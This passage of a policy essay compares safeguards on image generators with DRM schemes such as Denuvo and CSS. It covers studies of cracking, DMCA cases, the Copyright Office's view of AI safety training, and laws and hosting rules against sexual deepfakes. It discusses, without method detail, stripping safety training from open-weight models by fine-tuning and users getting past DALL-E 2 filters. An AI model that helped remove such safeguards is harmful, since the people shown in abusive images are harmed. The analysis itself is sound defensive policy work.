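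Two image models with unpublished weights show how much casual misuse depends on how easy it is. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, checked prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got past some of these safeguards, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence that people used the model at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Around the turn of 2026, by contrast, users of xAI's Grok produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour with its image-editing feature. DALL-E 2's safeguards seem to have prevented much of what Grok allowed.

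The disagreement is about how many of the people a safeguard stops will switch to another tool. Suppose that, without a safeguard, 1,000 people would use a new editor to undress photographs of people they know, making ten pictures each, or 10,000 in total. A safeguard deters 600 of them, because they would have to find a stripped version and get it running. If 450 of those switch to another tool, 150 give up, and there are 1,500 fewer pictures. If only 60 switch, there are 5,400 fewer. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The argument that safeguards are pointless because other tools are already available is right only if nearly everyone switches.

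### What an early crack costs a game

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, directly estimated what breakable copy protection is worth for games. He studied 86 games protected by Denuvo that came out on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes the sample. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he used player reviews and the number of people playing as substitutes.

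Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could mislead. If hackers cracked the most popular games first, the cracked games would sell better, and cracks would look harmless. TweakTown quotes Volckmann as relying on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". Two similar games may lose their protection at very different times for reasons unrelated to their sales, so he could compare their revenue from that point on. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* supports this, reporting that he found nothing about a game that explained how likely hackers were to crack it.

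Games cracked earlier lost more revenue. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have if the protection had held. A crack after six weeks cost about 5 percent, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* puts the average loss over the first twelve weeks at 15 percent and the median at 20 percent.

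A game that would otherwise earn $10 million would lose about $2 million if it were cracked in the first week and about $500,000 if it were cracked in the sixth. If the pattern still holds, the proportional loss for Capcom's *Pragmata*, which a hacker cracked within a month in 2026, would fall between the two.

Every game in the sample had Denuvo at release, so the estimate leaves out any sales lost because customers disliked Denuvo and didn't buy. Volckmann saw little reason for publishers to keep Denuvo for more than three months.

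### When music companies dropped their locks

Music companies had the opposite experience. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) uses differences in when the four major record companies gave up DRM. EMI removed it from its whole catalogue in 2007, while Sony, Universal and Warner didn't finish until 2009, so for a time shops sold similar albums with and without DRM.

Zhang followed 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's sales with the change at the other companies. Digital music was growing quickly, so a rise in EMI's sales alone would have been weak evidence that removing DRM helped. Zhang found that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10 percent, meaning that EMI's were 10 percent higher than if they had grown at the other companies' rate.

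The gain went to albums that had sold poorly. Their sales rose by 30 percent according to the 2014 version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* and by 40 percent according to the published version, while top sellers gained nothing. Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it, and DRM had prevented that sharing. To test this, she looked at artists who had also released albums with other companies. When EMI removed DRM from an artist's albums, that artist's less popular albums from other companies also sold better, even though those albums still had DRM.

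The study does not show that copying is harmless to musicians, because people could already copy the same albums from CDs. A lock on the downloaded version therefore did little to keep music off file-sharing networks and mainly inconvenienced people who had paid. For most of the Denuvo games, by contrast, pirates had no working copy until someone broke the protection.

If equally good unrestricted generators are available, a safeguard on an image generator resembles the lock on downloaded music, because people who want abusive pictures use those instead while honest users put up with any loss of quality. If the generator can do something no rival can, its safeguard is more like the lock on a new game and could prevent a good deal of misuse until someone removes it.

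### A leaked film and a new picture

Publishers earn most of a game's revenue soon after release, but misuse of an image generator can continue for as long as people run it. If a safeguard delays stripping by twelve weeks, and people would have misused the model at a steady rate for two years, the delay prevents about 12 percent of the misuse. Delaying the cracking of a game's DRM by twelve weeks protects nearly all of the game's income. Stable Diffusion 1.5's long popularity suggests that two years may be too short an estimate of how long misuse lasts.

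On the other hand, a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone to prevent harm, whereas a film has to leak only once. If N people try to break the film's lock and each has probability p of succeeding, the chance that it leaks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 10,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the lock and leaking the film, the probability of a leak is 99.995 percent. A stronger lock that halves each person's chance, or stops half of these people entirely, still leaves the probability above 99 percent, so it gives the studio almost no extra protection.

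Stripping a generator is like breaking the film's lock in that one person's work can serve everyone. But a stripped model sitting on a website has not yet harmed anyone in a picture. Somebody has to choose a victim, upload a photograph and generate the image, and then do it again for the next victim. If N people want to do this, a share q of them obtain a working model, and each makes k pictures, the number of abusive pictures is

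N × q × k

Halving q halves the number of pictures, even if thousands of people still make them. If the safeguard deters someone who doesn't then switch to another tool, one fewer person makes pictures of classmates or colleagues. Nobody else is likely to make the pictures that person would have made, whereas film studios gain little from deterring one pirate because the others already have the film.

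Once someone publishes an abusive picture, however, it spreads as a leaked film does. The victim can't get the copies back, and safeguards in the generator no longer have any effect on it.

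## What can law and hosting sites add once the weights are public?

The film studios had legal protection as well as CSS. In 1998, the year before DeCSS appeared, the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made it illegal to break the locks on copyrighted works or to supply tools for breaking them. The DMCA probably doesn't cover an image generator's safety training. Lawmakers have instead targeted abusive pictures and the tools people make to produce them, which leaves hosting sites to do much of the work of removing harmful models.

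### Separate bans on breaking locks and supplying tools

Section 1201 of the DMCA, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes, without the copyright owner's authority, decrypting the work or avoiding, removing or impairing the measure. A measure controls access if people normally must apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get access to the work. CSS easily fits this definition because a player has to supply a key.

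A separate rule forbids making, importing or providing tools for circumvention. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Its main purpose, by design, is to circumvent an access control.
2. It has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention.
3. Its supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention.

An ordinary computer meets none of these tests, although nobody could run DeCSS without one.

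The ban on tools is also harder to escape. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some users from the ban on circumvention if that ban interferes with lawful uses. These exemptions don't extend to tools, so a film teacher could be allowed to decrypt a DVD even though nobody is allowed to supply the program for doing it.

Congress delayed the ban on circumvention until October 2000, but not the ban on offering tools for it. In 1999, an American could therefore use DeCSS on their own disc without breaking section 1201, but could already be sued for offering the program to others.

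### DeCSS in court

Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In November 1999 he put DeCSS on its website with an article about the break and links to other sites that had the program. Eight studios sued under the ban on tools, and in August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

Corley appealed, arguing that a computer program is speech. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, since programmers read it to learn from one another. But the court held that Congress could regulate what code makes a computer do, whatever ideas the code expresses. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and reasoned that a government may restrict keys that open jail cells even if some of them have a slogan on them.

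Johansen might have wanted a DVD player for Linux. The judges noted that even if that had been the main purpose of DeCSS, Corley would still have failed the marketing test because he had promoted the program for copying films.

Links were a harder question, because a website's owner may not know everything on the pages the site links to. Judge Kaplan had required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked page, knew it was unlawful to offer, and kept the link in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld his order without deciding whether the law always requires such a strict test.

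A Norwegian court reached the opposite result under a different law. Prosecutors charged Johansen with unlawfully gaining access to data. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) reports that the judges found he had bought his films legitimately and that Norwegian law let him copy them for private use. They accepted that DeCSS might help people act unlawfully, but held that this was not enough to convict him as long as the program also had a lawful use. Prosecutors dropped the case on 5 January 2004, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

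The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued Andrew Bunner, a Linux user who had reposted DeCSS, and many others under California trade secret law. In January 2000, it won a preliminary order against publication. The Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) held that the order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) then found that trade secret law did not justify the order. Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the time the association sued, and an order against disclosure can't protect something that is no longer secret. The judges stressed that their ruling relied on limited evidence and did not settle the whole case.

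### What the lawsuits did to the supply of DeCSS

The legal campaign stopped some people from publishing DeCSS but never made it hard to find. In November 1999, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, an industry association had counted at least 118 web pages that carried the program or linked to it, in 11 US states and 11 countries. About 93 were still up.

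The threats also encouraged copying. The Berkman Klein Center's chronology dates the start of a campaign to repost DeCSS to around 5 November, the day after the first letters went out. Protesters handed out disks at the California courthouse and wore T-shirts with parts of the code on the back. A contest for new ways to spread DeCSS announced its winners in the same week as the California order.

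Corley's side told Judge Kaplan that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already everywhere. The judge admitted that this argument troubled him. But he reasoned that if publishers could avoid an order by pointing to others who had published, they would have every incentive to make sure that others did. He compared such publishers to someone who wants to burn a pasture and points out that a wildfire is already heading towards it.

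The disagreement is again over whether existing unsafe models make new safeguards pointless. The California judges treated the program's spread as decisive only because trade secret law does not protect information that has become public. A law against sexual images of real people protects the people shown, so it still has a purpose however many copies of a tool are circulating.

Section 1201 probably affected companies more than hobbyists. An American business could not safely build DeCSS into a product, so customers who wanted to copy a DVD had to find a program themselves. Lawsuits against individuals work best when few people have the necessary skill. That may be why Denuvo's 2026 suit against one hacker apparently helped persuade a separate group to disband. Re-training an image generator takes much less skill than breaking Denuvo, so suing a few people would probably achieve less.

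### Is safety training a lock on a copyrighted work?

The US government considered a closely related question in 2024. Researchers who test AI systems for bias and harmful behaviour feared that getting past a company's safeguards might violate section 1201, so they asked for an exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the request because the section didn't prohibit the research. The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

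Two opponents of the exemption, the DVD Copy Control Association and the body that licenses AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, feared that people would use it to break the protection on discs. They argued, among other things, that bypassing a safety guardrail gives nobody any more access to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that it was unclear which works, if any, the researchers were accessing. The two groups thus helped make the case that section 1201 does not cover AI safeguards.

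The Office considered external filters, "alignment training" (which includes safety fine-tuning), and hidden instructions that a company adds to the user's prompt. It found that none of these requires the user to supply information or go through a process to gain access. A model with all its safeguards in place will still respond to an almost unlimited variety of prompts, whereas someone without a key can't watch any of an encrypted film.

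The Office wrote briefly that a claim based on fine-tuning "would encounter several challenges" and that earlier safety training was unlikely to count as an effective control, which counts against giving it legal protection. One of its reasons was that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken this training, as the KAIST team later showed with cartoons.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* because it makes common research techniques less risky. But the Copyright Office is not a court, and it was considering services that companies run on their own servers. It had little evidence about downloadable models and left open whether copyright protects a trained model.

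The argument for applying section 1201 looks even weaker for an open-weight generator. The user already has the whole model. Safety training blocks pictures that haven't been generated yet, and the developer presumably has no copyright in them. Circumvention must also be done without the copyright owner's authority, but Black Forest Labs invites people to fine-tune its models.

If weights were encrypted and ran only on approved chips, decrypting them would closely resemble decrypting a DVD. Section 1201 might then apply, provided a court decided that copyright covers the weights.

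### Banning the picture or the purpose-built tool

DeCSS had one main use, decrypting DVDs, so the law could ban it without restricting computers. Someone who removes a generator's safety training can use the same software as someone who teaches it to draw their dog, and the developer's licence usually permits fine-tuning in general. A ban on fine-tuning software would mostly affect people doing nothing wrong. Lawmakers can more easily target abusive pictures, or tools made specifically to produce them.

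The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Removing a model's safety training, or uploading the altered model for others, doesn't by itself violate the Act. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult. It can apply to someone who never shares the image, though the police would first have to learn that it exists.

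Governments have been slower to restrict the tools. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making NCII. The UK government had already proposed such a ban for CSAM tools in its Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced in February 2025, the bill made it an offence to possess, make or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The word "adapted" could cover a general model fine-tuned for this purpose.

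In December 2025 the UK government said it would also ban nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The EU was close to banning such apps in July 2026, according to Stan.

Like section 1201, these measures depend on what a tool is for, which is often unclear with image generators. An adapter made to undress people in photographs has an obvious purpose, but one for drawing naked adults in general has lawful uses. An editor that will undress someone on request may be just as good at ordinary edits, such as changing the colour of a car. A test based on a tool's design would probably miss that editor, while a test based on marketing would catch an app that advertised undressing.

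Stan reports the argument that a ban on undressing apps won't address the problem, because AI Forensics found general image editors on Hugging Face that complied with a plain request to undress someone. The EU's ban answers this objection only if it also covers general tools that lack safeguards.

Law could also make safeguards easier to test. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations check whether a model can produce CSAM, because such checks would otherwise be a crime. If the checks included further training, they could provide the retraining test that FLUX.2's published evaluation lacked.

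### What a licence can require

A developer can set its own rules in the licence for the weights. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. The company says the licences for its most capable open-weight models prohibit unlawful use and require filters.

The two 4-billion-parameter [klein] models have a different licence, Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. It has no rule about filters or abusive pictures. One of them is the popular base model that Black Forest Labs promotes for fine-tuning. Someone who turns it into a tool for abuse may be committing a crime, but the licence gives the company little ground to object.

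Black Forest Labs calls its restrictive licences "enforceable", while *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes usage terms for open-weight models as "effectively unenforceable". Each description fits some users. The company can find a business that sells access to a modified FLUX model, and that business has money and customers to lose, but the company can't see what an anonymous person does on a home computer. Its legal claim may also be weaker against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the licence, especially if copyright turns out not to cover them.

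Black Forest Labs also looks for abuse after release and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models. It gives no figures for how many requests it has sent or how often they succeed. A developer can send such requests without winning a lawsuit, but if the host refuses, the developer must rely on its licence.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

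In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. The news site 404 Media reported that thousands of these models were on Hugging Face within about two months. Transformer found that a few users had uploaded most of the sexual ones it examined, apparently as part of an effort to archive Civitai. A public search tool helped visitors find the copies.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent". The models were still available more than a week after the first report. The company told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report it. When the journalists sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some models but left others up, and did not ban the main uploaders. One adapter for sexual content depicting a teenage-looking actress had been on the site for almost five months.

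Most of these files were adapters for generators that other people had already built to make pornography. Better safety training in a new model would not have affected them, but the site hosting them could have deleted them.

The copying shows that a ban on one site can fail much as the studios' letters did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also describes a separate site that exists to preserve Civitai's models and evade its moderation. The ban may still have deterred some people who browsed Civitai, because they now had to learn that an archive existed and find a way to search it. Nobody appears to have measured how many downloads the ban prevented.

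Hosts probably have more influence over models than they had over DeCSS. People could print parts of DeCSS on a T-shirt, and almost any website could hold the whole program. A model takes up several gigabytes, and few sites will store and deliver thousands of files that large for free. *Video Deepfake Abuse* therefore treats the main distribution sites as bottlenecks in the supply of abusive tools. Adapters are easier to share, but people still need somewhere to find them.

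A host can also act against repeat uploaders, who supplied many of the celebrity models on Civitai. If a site only deletes a model after a complaint, the uploader can post another from the same account. Banning the account and blocking exact copies of deleted files would force the uploader to start again, though a slightly altered file could get past a simple check for copies.
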